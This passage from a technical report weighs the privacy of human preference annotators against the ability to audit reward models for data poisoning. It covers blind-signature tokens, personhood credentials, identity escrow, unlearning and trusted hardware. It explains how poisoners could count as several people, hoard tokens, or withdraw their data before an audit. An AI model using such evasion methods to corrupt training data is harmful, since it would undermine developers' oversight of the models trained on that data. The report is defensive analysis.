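The simplest remedy is to make annotators log in and to accept only one contribution per account in each round. Each aggregator can then check that a batch comes from enough different accounts. But in Geoghegan and colleagues' protocol, annotators' devices send everything to the lead aggregator, which forwards the encrypted shares meant for the second aggregator. The second aggregator so needs its own evidence of each login, or the lead aggregator could invent annotators.

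A login reveals who took part and when, though not what they answered. A dishonest aggregator could use this information to single out one person's contributions. The login also attaches a name to any failed check, and to the answers if the two aggregators combine their shares.

An *anonymising proxy* is a separate server that removes the sender's internet address and forwards the encrypted contribution. The proxy can also check the sender's login. It then knows who contributed but can't read the contribution, and the aggregators process contributions without knowing whose they are. The aggregators have to trust the proxy to count people correctly.

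### How an anonymous token works

Tokens let both aggregators check for themselves. *The Privacy Pass Architecture* (Davidson, Iyengar and Wood, 2024) divides the work among an *attester*, which checks that someone qualifies, an *issuer*, which signs tokens, and an *origin*, which accepts them. Here, a labelling vendor that knows its workers could be the attester, and the aggregators would be the origin.

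The issuer signs a number without seeing it, which is called a *blind signature*. In a toy version with arithmetic modulo 33, the issuer signs a number by raising it to a secret power, 7. Anyone can check a signature by raising it to the power 3, which should give back the original number.

1. The worker logs in to the vendor, which confirms that they haven't yet received a token for this round.
2. The worker's device picks a random serial number, say 5, and a random blinding number, say 2. It sends the issuer 5 × 2³ = 40, which is 7 modulo 33.
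3. The issuer signs the 7 by calculating 7⁷, which is 28 modulo 33, and returns the 28.
4. The device divides 28 by the blinding number and gets 14. The token is the pair (5, 14).
5. Later, the device attaches the token to a contribution. Each aggregator checks that 14³ is 5 modulo 33 and that no one has already used serial number 5, then records it as spent.

The issuer saw 7 and 28, and the aggregators see 5 and 14. They can't match these numbers even if they compare records, because a worker with serial number 10 and blinding number 16 would also have sent the issuer a 7. Every other usable serial number also has a blinding number that produces 7.

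With a modulus this small, anyone could work out the secret power. Real tokens use a 2,048-bit modulus, and issuing one takes about half a kilobyte of communication, according to Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025). Issuing tokens for 500 rounds would take about 250 kilobytes in total, while the LoRA adapter update described earlier takes about 98 kilobytes per share each round.

The issuer needs a new signing key for each round, because otherwise a worker could save up 47 tokens and use them all in one round. It also has to use the same key for everyone, since a special key for one worker would make that worker's token recognisable. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) proposes that devices accept only keys from a public list.

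An aggregator could also take the token from an honest contribution and attach it to a fake one. To prevent this, the device could use a fresh public key as the serial number and sign the contribution with the matching private key.

### Who should issue the tokens?

Blind signatures don't hide when a token is requested or spent. A worker who spends a token a minute after requesting it is hidden only among the people who requested tokens around that time. *STAR* (Akama, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 2026) points out that the organisations running Privacy Pass could use timing to match requests to spent tokens if they colluded. Devices can reduce the risk by collecting tokens well before they need them.

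Davidson and colleagues advise against using account logins to decide who qualifies for a token when one organisation is attester, issuer and origin. A developer that employs its own annotators and fills all three roles would be in this position. Account logins are acceptable if the attester is separate, so an outside vendor could check names while the aggregators see only tokens.

That separation doesn't stop a developer from inventing annotators. If the developer runs the issuer, it can sign as many tokens as it likes and fill a batch with one real person and many fake ones. The organisation running the second aggregator would be a better issuer, though it would still have to trust the vendor not to vouch for workers who don't exist.

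### One credential for many rounds

Collecting hundreds of tokens is clumsy, so cryptographers have designed credentials that a person can use repeatedly without anyone being able to link the uses. *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (Faz Hernandez, Yun and Wood, 2026) describes one, ARC, that would have suited this purpose. An annotator could have used a single ARC credential once in every round. But the working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body, stopped work on ARC in July 2026 because it couldn't find an attractive version whose uses would stay unlinkable even to someone with a quantum computer.

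Patton (2026) explains in *Late binding with PQ privacy* that each use of ARC produces a tag calculated from a secret that never changes, so a quantum computer could work back from stored tags to link one person's uses. It could forge new basic tokens but not link old ones, because the records don't contain the information needed to match them.

Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT), specified in *Anonymous Credit Tokens* (Schlesinger, Katz and Faz-Hernandez, 2026), also stay unlinkable against quantum computers. The issuer grants a balance of credits, and each time the holder spends some, the issuer returns a new credential for the rest. The holder can't spend again until the new credential arrives, so the issuer could enforce one contribution per round by withholding it until the round ends.

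ACT also offers a way to exclude a cheat without identifying them. Once an issuer has signed basic tokens, it can't cancel one person's remaining supply. Schlesinger notes in *Anonymous Credit Tokens Privacy Pass Integration* that an ACT issuer can refuse to return the credential. If a contribution fails the norm check, the aggregators could ask the issuer to refuse, and the sender couldn't take part in later rounds without registering again.

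Akama and colleagues instead count each credential's uses inside protected server hardware designed to keep its contents secret even from the server's operator. One processor core handles about 13,900 requests per second, so one request from each of 10,000 annotators would take less than a second. Annotators have to trust the hardware, and the security analysis excludes physical attacks on it. Like the token schemes, the system limits uses per credential and relies on an identity check at registration to stop one person from getting several credentials.

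### Proving that annotators are different people

Porcelli cites John Douceur's result that Sybil attacks are always possible without a central authority to certify identities. The practical question is what evidence that authority should accept.

| Evidence | What it assumes | How one person could get several credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Account or phone number | Extra ones are expensive | Buy more |
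| Genuine device | People have one each | Buy more |
| Government ID | The state issues one per person, and the issuer can recognise repeat applicants | Apply again under a new pseudonym |
| Face or iris scan | The scanner is honest and matching is accurate | Change appearance, or enrol twice at once |
| Employer's records | The employer doesn't invent staff | Work for several employers |

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig et al., 2024) sets two requirements for a credential that proves someone is a person without revealing who they are. An issuer must give each person at most one credential, and its uses must be unlinkable across services, even if the services and the issuer collude. A government could, for example, give one to everyone with a tax number. But the limit applies per issuer, so a developer that accepts credentials from five issuers may count one person five times.

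Porcelli's proposal uses the digital identity wallets that EU countries must offer by December 2026. The wallet proves to an issuer that its holder has a state-issued ID, and the issuer then signs a fixed number of blind tokens. The issuer counts tokens by pseudonym, but the current wallet design lets people delete a pseudonym and create another, so someone can show their ID again and collect a second set. The issuer could prevent this by recognising the ID itself, but that would make people trackable, and it wouldn't work if the wallet used a different copy of the ID each time.

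Biometric checks make errors too. Wang, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *BioBind*, tested face matching on people who deliberately changed their appearance, and 1.8% of their attempts to enrol again succeeded. At that rate, getting eight extra credentials would take about 440 attempts, so it matters whether staff limit repeated attempts. The paper also describes how one person could get two credentials by starting two enrolments at once. Both checks correctly find no earlier record, so the system issues both credentials unless it repeats the check before issuing each one.

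### Paid workers and the traces they leave

A vendor already knows whom it pays, so it can easily give each worker one token per round. But someone registered with three vendors would get three tokens unless the vendors share a way of recognising the same person. A vendor paid by volume also has a reason to invent workers.

Even with perfect tokens, ordinary business records can link a worker to an upload. The answers would stay hidden, but the worker would no longer be protected from being singled out. If 10,000 contributions arrive evenly over an eight-hour day, about one arrives every three seconds. A platform that logs when each worker finishes could then match many workers to their uploads. Geoghegan and colleagues suggest rounding timestamps and having devices send contributions at regular intervals, whatever the person has been doing.

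Task assignment also makes annotators easier to identify. If 10,000 annotators work in 20 equal groups and each upload carries a group label, a worker is hidden among 500 people instead of 10,000. If a language has only two annotators, a label for that language narrows the worker to one of two people. Annotators who write prompts or explanations may also be identifiable by their style. At a July 2026 meeting of a privacy research group, one of the three main presentations was about using language models to identify anonymous people online at scale, according to the minutes (IETF, 2026).

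### Paying people without linking pay to answers

The vendor can pay by the hour or for each set of comparisons a worker completes, without seeing any answers. If the developer wants to pay only for contributions that the aggregators accept, it can use blind signatures in the other direction.

1. The device creates a random receipt number, blinds it and attaches it to the contribution.
2. If the contribution passes the checks, an aggregator signs the blinded number and returns it through the proxy.
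3. The device removes the blinding and stores the receipt.
4. At the end of the month, the worker logs in to payroll under their own name and hands in all their receipts. Payroll checks the signatures, makes sure that no one has already used the receipts, and pays.

Payroll learns how many of the worker's contributions passed, but not which uploads they were. Cashing a receipt immediately would bring back the timing problem, and a special rate for an unusual task would reveal who did it.

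Paying for quality reveals more, because if a worker completed 20 sets and has 19 receipts, payroll can infer that one set probably failed. A visible rejection matters little if the set failed a norm check, but it can reveal a worker's views if the check depends on opinions. Paying per label is difficult when workers send gradients, because the aggregators can't tell how many labels went into one vector.

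### Chatbot users and borrowed identities

Accounts are a poor way to count people on a large public service. Porcelli cites Meta's own count, in which roughly 10% of the accounts active each month are duplicates and roughly 4% are false. Most of these accounts probably have nothing to do with poisoning, but a limit applied per account would still count some people more than once.

A chatbot developer could let anyone use the service but train only on feedback from people with a personhood credential. This would make fake accounts much less useful. It would also leave out people who can't get a credential or don't want one, so the model would learn the preferences of those who enrol.

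None of these systems can detect whether the person using a token is the one who obtained it. Davidson and colleagues describe a *hoarding attack*, in which many people obtain tokens and pass them to one user. On Idena, a network that tested whether its members were human, some members rented their keys to people who controlled many keys at once, according to Porcelli. A limit of one contribution per person still helps, because an attacker has to find and pay a new person for each extra contribution, but it offers little protection against someone willing to pay a dozen people.

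Davidson and colleagues suggest looking for hoarding by comparing the circumstances in which people obtain and spend tokens. Tokens issued to people in 40 countries but spent from one data centre would look suspicious. An anonymising proxy removes the internet addresses needed for this comparison, so the proxy's operator would have to do the comparison.

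## Where do annotator privacy and auditing conflict?

Annotator privacy and auditing conflict when an auditor needs to read one person's labels or know that several labels came from the same person. Answering most of the useful questions after a suspected attack requires one or the other. A developer that keeps only sums may be able to tell that its model has gone wrong, and roughly when, but it can't identify who was responsible or remove only their influence.

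### What an auditor would want to know

Suppose a reward model has started to favour responses that praise a small company, and an auditor has to find out why. With full logs, the auditor can see each label next to the worker's name. Pseudonymous logs replace the name with a code, and another organisation holds the key, a list that matches codes to names. If the aggregators keep only secret-shared sums, the auditor can see only the totals.

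| Question | Full logs | Pseudonymous logs | Secret-shared sums only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which labels were false? | Yes, if someone can check the answers | Yes, in the same way | No, though vote counts show which comparisons look odd |
| Who gave them? | Yes, down to the account | Only if the key holder agrees | No |
| What else did that person label? | Yes | Yes, under the same code | No |
| Can the developer remove it all? | Yes, by retraining without it | Yes, in the same way | Only by discarding whole batches |
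| Did someone pay or coerce them? | Sometimes, after questioning them | Only after the key holder names them | No |
| Did one vendor supply the labels? | Yes | Yes, if the log records the vendor | Only with separate totals arranged in advance |

An auditor can't tell from a sum which labels were false, because many sets of labels add up to the same total. If 600 of 1,000 annotators vote for response A, about 10²⁹⁰ sets of votes would give that result. The auditor learns even less from gradients, since each one combines all of a person's labels.

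Finding out who gave a label is no easier. Even if an aggregator knows which account uploaded a share, reading the vote requires both aggregators' shares, which may no longer exist. Geoghegan and colleagues let each aggregator keep only a running total for each batch, plus the upload numbers it needs to catch duplicates.

To find a person's other labels, the auditor needs an identifier that stays the same across uploads, which anonymous tokens are designed to remove. Even if someone confesses to poisoning one round and proves which upload was theirs, the auditor can't find their uploads in the other 46 rounds.

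Bribery and coercion leave little trace in the labels, so an auditor has to identify and question the annotator. But hiding labels can also make bribery harder, as secret ballots do. An insider who can read the logs can check that a bribed worker clicked as instructed. Secret sharing hides the labels from that insider, so the worker could take the money and still answer honestly. This protection is incomplete, because a worker can film their screen as proof.

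### Removing what a poisoner did

With full or pseudonymous logs, the developer can delete the poisoner's labels and retrain the reward model. This may be expensive, but it works even if the attack spanned many rounds.

A developer who sees only the sums of annotators' contributions doesn't know what to subtract to remove an attacker's influence. Even if the developer knew the attacker's exact contributions, subtracting them wouldn't undo the attack, because honest annotators respond to the model the attacker has already changed. Suppose a model has one weight, which starts at 0, and honest annotators want it to be 1. Their contributions move it halfway there in each round. An attacker pushes it down by 0.4 in the first round and then leaves.

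- Without the attacker, the weight goes from 0 to 0.5 and then to 0.75.
- With the attacker, it goes from 0 to 0.1. Honest annotators then move it by 0.45, to 0.55.
- Adding the missing 0.4 back gives 0.95, which is too high, because the honest annotators had already repaired part of the damage.

Researchers working on *federated unlearning* try to correct for this. The survey *Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks* (2026) describes a common approach in which the server stores the updates from every training round and, to remove a client, recalibrates them without that client's influence. The server must therefore keep a detailed log, although the log contains vectors instead of labels.

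Annotators may also want to remove their own data. *EFU* (2025) describes a system in which a participant can do this without the server noticing or being able to refuse. That suits someone exercising a legal right to erasure, but it would also let a poisoner withdraw their influence before an audit, leaving the auditor without evidence that the poisoner had changed the model.

### Why developers keep logs

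Logs let a developer judge each worker on many answers rather than one. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method, still in use, that estimates each person's error rate by comparing their answers with other people's answers to the same questions. A developer can use such estimates to retrain careless workers or give more weight to careful workers' answers.

Logs can also expose an annotator who lies about only one subject, which a total would hide. Suppose half of honest annotators prefer the response that praises the small company. Someone choosing at random would pick it all 20 times in 20 comparisons about once in a million tries, so a developer with 50,000 annotators should look closely at anyone who does. That person might sincerely admire the company, but the developer can use the logs to find them and ask.

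In NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), American, Australian, New Zealand and British agencies advise organisations to track where data came from in a signed ledger that allows additions but no changes, partly because this helps to find the source of maliciously modified data. They want organisations to digitally sign datasets used for reinforcement learning from human feedback, and anyone who revises a dataset to sign the revision.

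But a developer can follow much of this advice without recording annotators' names. For example, a developer can sign a dataset to prove that nobody has changed it since, without knowing who supplied the labels. The agencies also recommend collecting less data, anonymising it, and using differential privacy and secure multi-party computation, which includes secret-shared sums. They caution that the amount of computation required may limit the use of such techniques.

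### What a log can expose

A recent security breach at Mercor, a company that recruits experts to produce training data, illustrates the risk. Mercor, whose customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, confirmed the breach in April 2026, according to *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026).

The Next Web (2026) put the exposed data at about four terabytes. According to court filings and the hackers' claims, this included a 211-gigabyte user database and about three terabytes of interview videos and identity documents. The exposed data may also include the names and Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 contractors and customers. Bindley (2026) reported in *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data* that workers had filed at least seven class-action lawsuits within weeks. Their allegations cover facial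 biometric data and screenshots of their computers.

Secret-sharing the labels would have protected little of the reported data, because most of it was about who the workers were, and a vendor needs some of that to pay people and make sure they are real. The screenshots are a more direct problem for the proposal because they let a vendor read the labels before the worker's device splits them into shares.

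Quality-control records can leak too. In June 2025 Business Insider reported that Scale AI, another large data-labelling company, had left internal documents open to anyone with the link. Some of them listed workers by name or email address as suspected cheats. Such a list could harm a wrongly accused worker even if it contained none of their labels.

Replacing annotators' names with codes protects their privacy only if nobody can link the codes back to them. Lease, Hullman and colleagues showed in *Mechanical Turk is Not Anonymous* (2013) that workers' codes on Amazon's crowdsourcing platform matched the codes of their ordinary Amazon profiles. Anyone with a worker's code could search the web for it and might find the worker's name, photograph or product reviews.

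Even a random code may not keep an annotator anonymous, because the pattern of answers can identify someone. If everyone judges the same 20 comparisons and opinion on each is evenly split, a colleague who remembers your 20 answers could probably pick you out from 50,000 people, and then read everything else you labelled. A long record of each annotator's answers helps an auditor find people who are poisoning the data, but it also makes honest annotators easier to identify. The risk is greater for chatbot users, because their prompts can also identify them.

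### Which rules apply to whom

The rules in the table neither directly require AI developers to record which annotator gave which preference label nor ban such records outright.

| Rule | Whom it covers | What it means for logs |
|---|---|---|
| The NSA and its partners' guidance | Mainly organisations that use AI in daily operations, including US defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure | Recommends tracing data to its source, but is not binding |
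| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Providers of high-risk AI systems, such as many used in hiring, that train models on data | Calls for sound management of data, including its origin and labelling |
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Providers of general-purpose AI models on the EU market, with exemptions for some open-source models | Requires documentation of where training data came from and how the provider selected it |
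| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Organisations established in the EU, and others that offer goods or services to people there or monitor their behaviour there | Allows only the personal data that a stated purpose needs, for only as long as it needs them |
| EU Platform Work Directive | Platforms that organise paid work done in the EU and use automated monitoring or decision-making | Restricts what automated systems may do with workers' data |

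Under the AI Act, a developer could probably document its preference data by vendor, date, labelling instructions and quality checks. Article 15 requires providers of high-risk systems to guard against data poisoning where appropriate, which gives them a reason to keep more detail. But a preference dataset for a general chatbot doesn't fall under the high-risk rules just because it trains an AI model.

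Under the GDPR, preventing fraud can be a legitimate reason to keep a log, so a developer could argue that it needs names to trace poisoners. Its case would be weaker if it only wanted to cap each person's influence, because it can do that without reading anyone's labels. Pseudonymous logs usually remain personal data for an organisation that can get the key linking pseudonyms to people. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that pseudonymised data might not be personal data for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify anyone.

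The EU's Platform Work Directive bars platforms from using automated systems to infer a worker's political opinions, religion or health from personal data. An outlier filter that sorted annotators by political views could therefore be illegal, even if it caught attackers. The directive covers self-employed workers as well as employees, but not unpaid users who click a thumbs-up button or annotators who work outside the EU. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law.

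The directive also requires a human to make any decision to suspend a worker's account. If an automated system supported the decision, the platform must give written reasons. A failed norm check is easy to explain, but a similarity score lowered by hidden answers is not, because neither the worker nor the human reviewer could check it. In such cases, workers may need a record to defend themselves.

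### An identity that two parties must open

One compromise is *identity escrow*, in which two organisations each hold half of the information needed to name an annotator. The annotator's device splits their registration number into two secret shares, encrypts one for each organisation and attaches both to the contribution. The device must also prove that the hidden number is the one the vendor issued to this annotator, because otherwise an attacker could attach a colleague's number.

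Annotators have to trust at least one of the two organisations to refuse improper requests. An insider at one learns nothing from that organisation's share, but could block an investigation by withholding it. Insiders at both could work together to identify every annotator. A developer and a vendor that depends on its business would therefore be a bad pair, since the developer could pressure the vendor to agree to an improper request.

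Escrow doesn't help an auditor decide which annotator to identify. If the labels stay hidden, the only obvious candidates are annotators whose contributions fail a norm or quality check, and a careful poisoner passes both. Escrow works better with pseudonymous logs, where the auditor can look for evidence in the labels before asking for a name.

Both organisations should also require more evidence than a flag from an automated test before they identify an annotator. Suppose eight of 10,000 annotators are attackers, and a test flags 90% of attackers and 1% of honest annotators. It would flag about seven attackers and 100 honest annotators, so if the organisations identified everyone flagged, about 93% of those people would be innocent.

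### Stored shares and a second count

The aggregators could keep their shares after a round and add them up again, leaving out a suspect group's shares. An auditor could then choose the groups after seeing something odd, which the usual rules don't allow. Storage isn't the main obstacle, since shares from 10,000 annotators over 500 rounds would take about 490 gigabytes on each aggregator's servers for the LoRA adapter described earlier.

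The main danger is that the aggregators could combine their shares at any time while the shares exist, so annotators have to trust them for longer than a single round. A thief who broke into both aggregators could read years of contributions, although an insider at only one would learn nothing.

Each new total also reveals more, so publishing four totals that cover the same people takes about twice as much noise in each as publishing one would. Before collecting the data, the operators should therefore decide how many second counts to allow. Geoghegan and colleagues advise that every party explicitly agree before a deployment drops the rule that each contribution counts only once. The standard's version of Prio also requires that rule, so a system for second counts would need its own security analysis.

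Liu, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Unlearning with Certified Client Removal*, used stored shares to remove a client from a trained model. Two servers keep shares of every client's gradients from every round, along with the public models.

1. The servers find the rounds in which the target's gradients most resembled the overall change in the model, without revealing those gradients.
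2. They return to the initial model and replay those rounds without the target, estimating what the other clients would have sent to the corrected model.
3. Every so often, they ask the remaining clients for fresh gradients to correct the estimates.

The result was close to that of retraining without the client, although slightly more of a planted backdoor survived. With only 20 clients and a simple model that reads handwritten digits, preparation took more than five hours and the calculation another hour, and the servers exchanged about 3.6 terabytes of data. The security analysis assumes that both servers follow the protocol, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest server might manipulate the exchange to learn more. The method also requires someone to tell the servers which client to remove.

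An auditor could look for the attacker by adding up the shares in overlapping groups. *FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) adapted this method from medical testing. Say annotators 1, 2 and 4 form one group and annotators 2, 3 and 5 form another. If both totals look poisoned and there is only one attacker, it must be annotator 2, the only member of both groups.

Overlapping groups also reduce privacy, because the server can add and subtract their totals. Xhemrishi and colleagues prove that annotators are only as protected as the smallest set of people whose combined contributions the server can isolate. In the example, that set has three people. If the groups were {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2}, subtracting one total from the other would reveal annotator 3's contribution.

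*FedGT* worked well in tests with 15 clients and image data, and it is designed for up to about 50 clients. It would have difficulty with 30 attackers scattered among 10,000 annotators. If the annotators were split into groups of 500, more than three quarters of the groups would contain at least one attacker, and the noise needed for annotator-level privacy would usually hide the effect of one or two attackers.

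### Deleting labels after a fixed time

A developer could keep full or pseudonymous logs for a short time and then delete them. If the 133 million exchanges on Anthropic's platforms were spread evenly over the year, a 30-day limit would leave about 11 million exposed to theft at any time.

The time limit for keeping labels should start when the developer releases the model that used them, not when annotators supply them. Training and testing can take weeks, and a problem may appear only when the public starts using the model. If the developer has deleted the labels by then, the auditor has no better evidence than if the system had kept only sums.

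Everyone has to trust whoever deletes the logs, because an insider could copy them first and outsiders can't prove that no copy exists. A common method is to encrypt the logs and later destroy the key, which makes every encrypted copy unreadable. This doesn't help if someone has already saved the key or a decrypted copy.

Deleting data is also hard to reconcile with keeping a permanent ledger. The NSA and its partners recommend a database that only allows additions, but accept that organisations may need to remove older material. A developer could delete the labels but keep a signed fingerprint of the dataset, a short code calculated from its contents. An auditor could then check whether a surviving copy was genuine, but could not use the fingerprint to reconstruct a deleted one.

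### Hardware that reads the labels

A *trusted execution environment* is a protected part of a processor that keeps its memory encrypted, so the computer's operator can't normally read it. It can also produce an *attestation*, a signed report of the software it is running. An auditor's program could read every raw label inside this environment and release only noisy results.

Google has built a system of this kind, though not for preference labels. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works.

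1. The user's device encrypts the data and attaches a list of the programs that may process it.
2. A key service, which itself runs in protected hardware, gives the decryption key only to those programs.
3. Inside the protected hardware, a language model reads each upload separately and answers a question about it, such as what topic it concerns.
4. Another program limits how much each upload can affect the result, adds up the answers and adds noise.
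5. The analyst sees only the noisy totals.

Outsiders can inspect the code. Before sending any data, devices check that a public log lists both the key service's software and the processing rules. Google uses the system to learn what people record with its Recorder app, if they have agreed to help improve the app. In *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, Lagzdin and Ramage (2025) report a privacy guarantee of ε = 1 for each user. According to Cheu and colleagues, the system currently protects each upload separately, so a guarantee for a whole person depends on how often their device uploads.

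The language model can read details that an ordinary sum loses, which is a great advantage for an auditor. The analyst can also change the question without weakening the guarantee. For example, an auditor could ask how many annotators preferred a response that made a false claim about the small company. If each person adds at most 1 to the count and the noise has a standard deviation of 7.6, as in the earlier examples, a group of a hundred such annotators would stand out, but a group of eight might not. The statistical limit on detection still applies to everything the hardware releases, as does a cap on how many results can use each upload.

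The program has to add noise to its settings as well as its answers. Cheu and colleagues describe a system that sets a limit at the 83rd percentile of the number of categories each person contributes to. An attacker mixes Alice's upload with 82 fake people who contribute to one category and 17 who contribute to two. The 83rd percentile is then the number of categories Alice contributes to, so the limit reveals whether she also contributed to an embarrassing category. Google's system therefore calculates such limits with differential privacy.

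Annotators have to trust the chip maker, which Google's design assumes doesn't collude with the operator, and trust that someone competent has examined the published code. An insider could still observe how long the programs run, which parts of memory they use and how large the encrypted files are, all of which may leak information. Outsiders also can't verify when the key service deletes old keys, because the operator controls the clock it uses.

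The hardware has had serious flaws. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) showed that someone who controls a server with a first-generation AMD chip of this type can forge its attestations, and could then get devices to send data to a program that reveals it. Google's system uses the same AMD technology, but this attack threatens it only if it runs on chips of that generation.

Two other attacks from 2025 require someone to attach a device to the server's memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) points out that guarded data centres offer better protection against these attacks. That is reassuring if the annotators are worried about intruders, but much less so if they are worried about the company that employs the guards.

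Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* describes a newer design that combines trusted hardware with cryptographic summation, so users depend less on any single party. This should make a hardware flaw less damaging. But if the cryptography reveals only sums, the auditor again cannot read individual labels.

### Where the two goals agree

A norm bound, which caps the size of each contribution, works equally well whether or not the developer can see individual contributions. A developer with full logs can shrink each account's contribution before training, and probably should, because tracing a poisoner after release is too late to prevent the harm. If contributions are secret-shared among aggregators and only their sum is revealed, the same bound limits a poisoner's influence, and a breach of one aggregator exposes no labels.

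Auditors can also use records that contain nothing about individual annotators. A developer can digitally sign and keep every noisy total, every model version and the annotators' instructions. If a bias appears during 500 rounds of training and then persists, an auditor can find the round in which it first passed a chosen threshold by testing about nine saved models, halving the range of possible rounds each time.

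The developer can then restore a version of the model from before the attack and collect new contributions. This discards the later work of honest annotators, but nobody has to learn who the attacker was. A slow attack would be harder to undo, because there might be no clear point at which the model went wrong.

Vendors can also delete much of their workers' identity data without hindering an audit of the labels. An auditor can't learn from a recording of a job interview why a reward model favours a certain company. Once a vendor has confirmed that a worker is a real person and set up their pay, it may have little reason to keep the recording.
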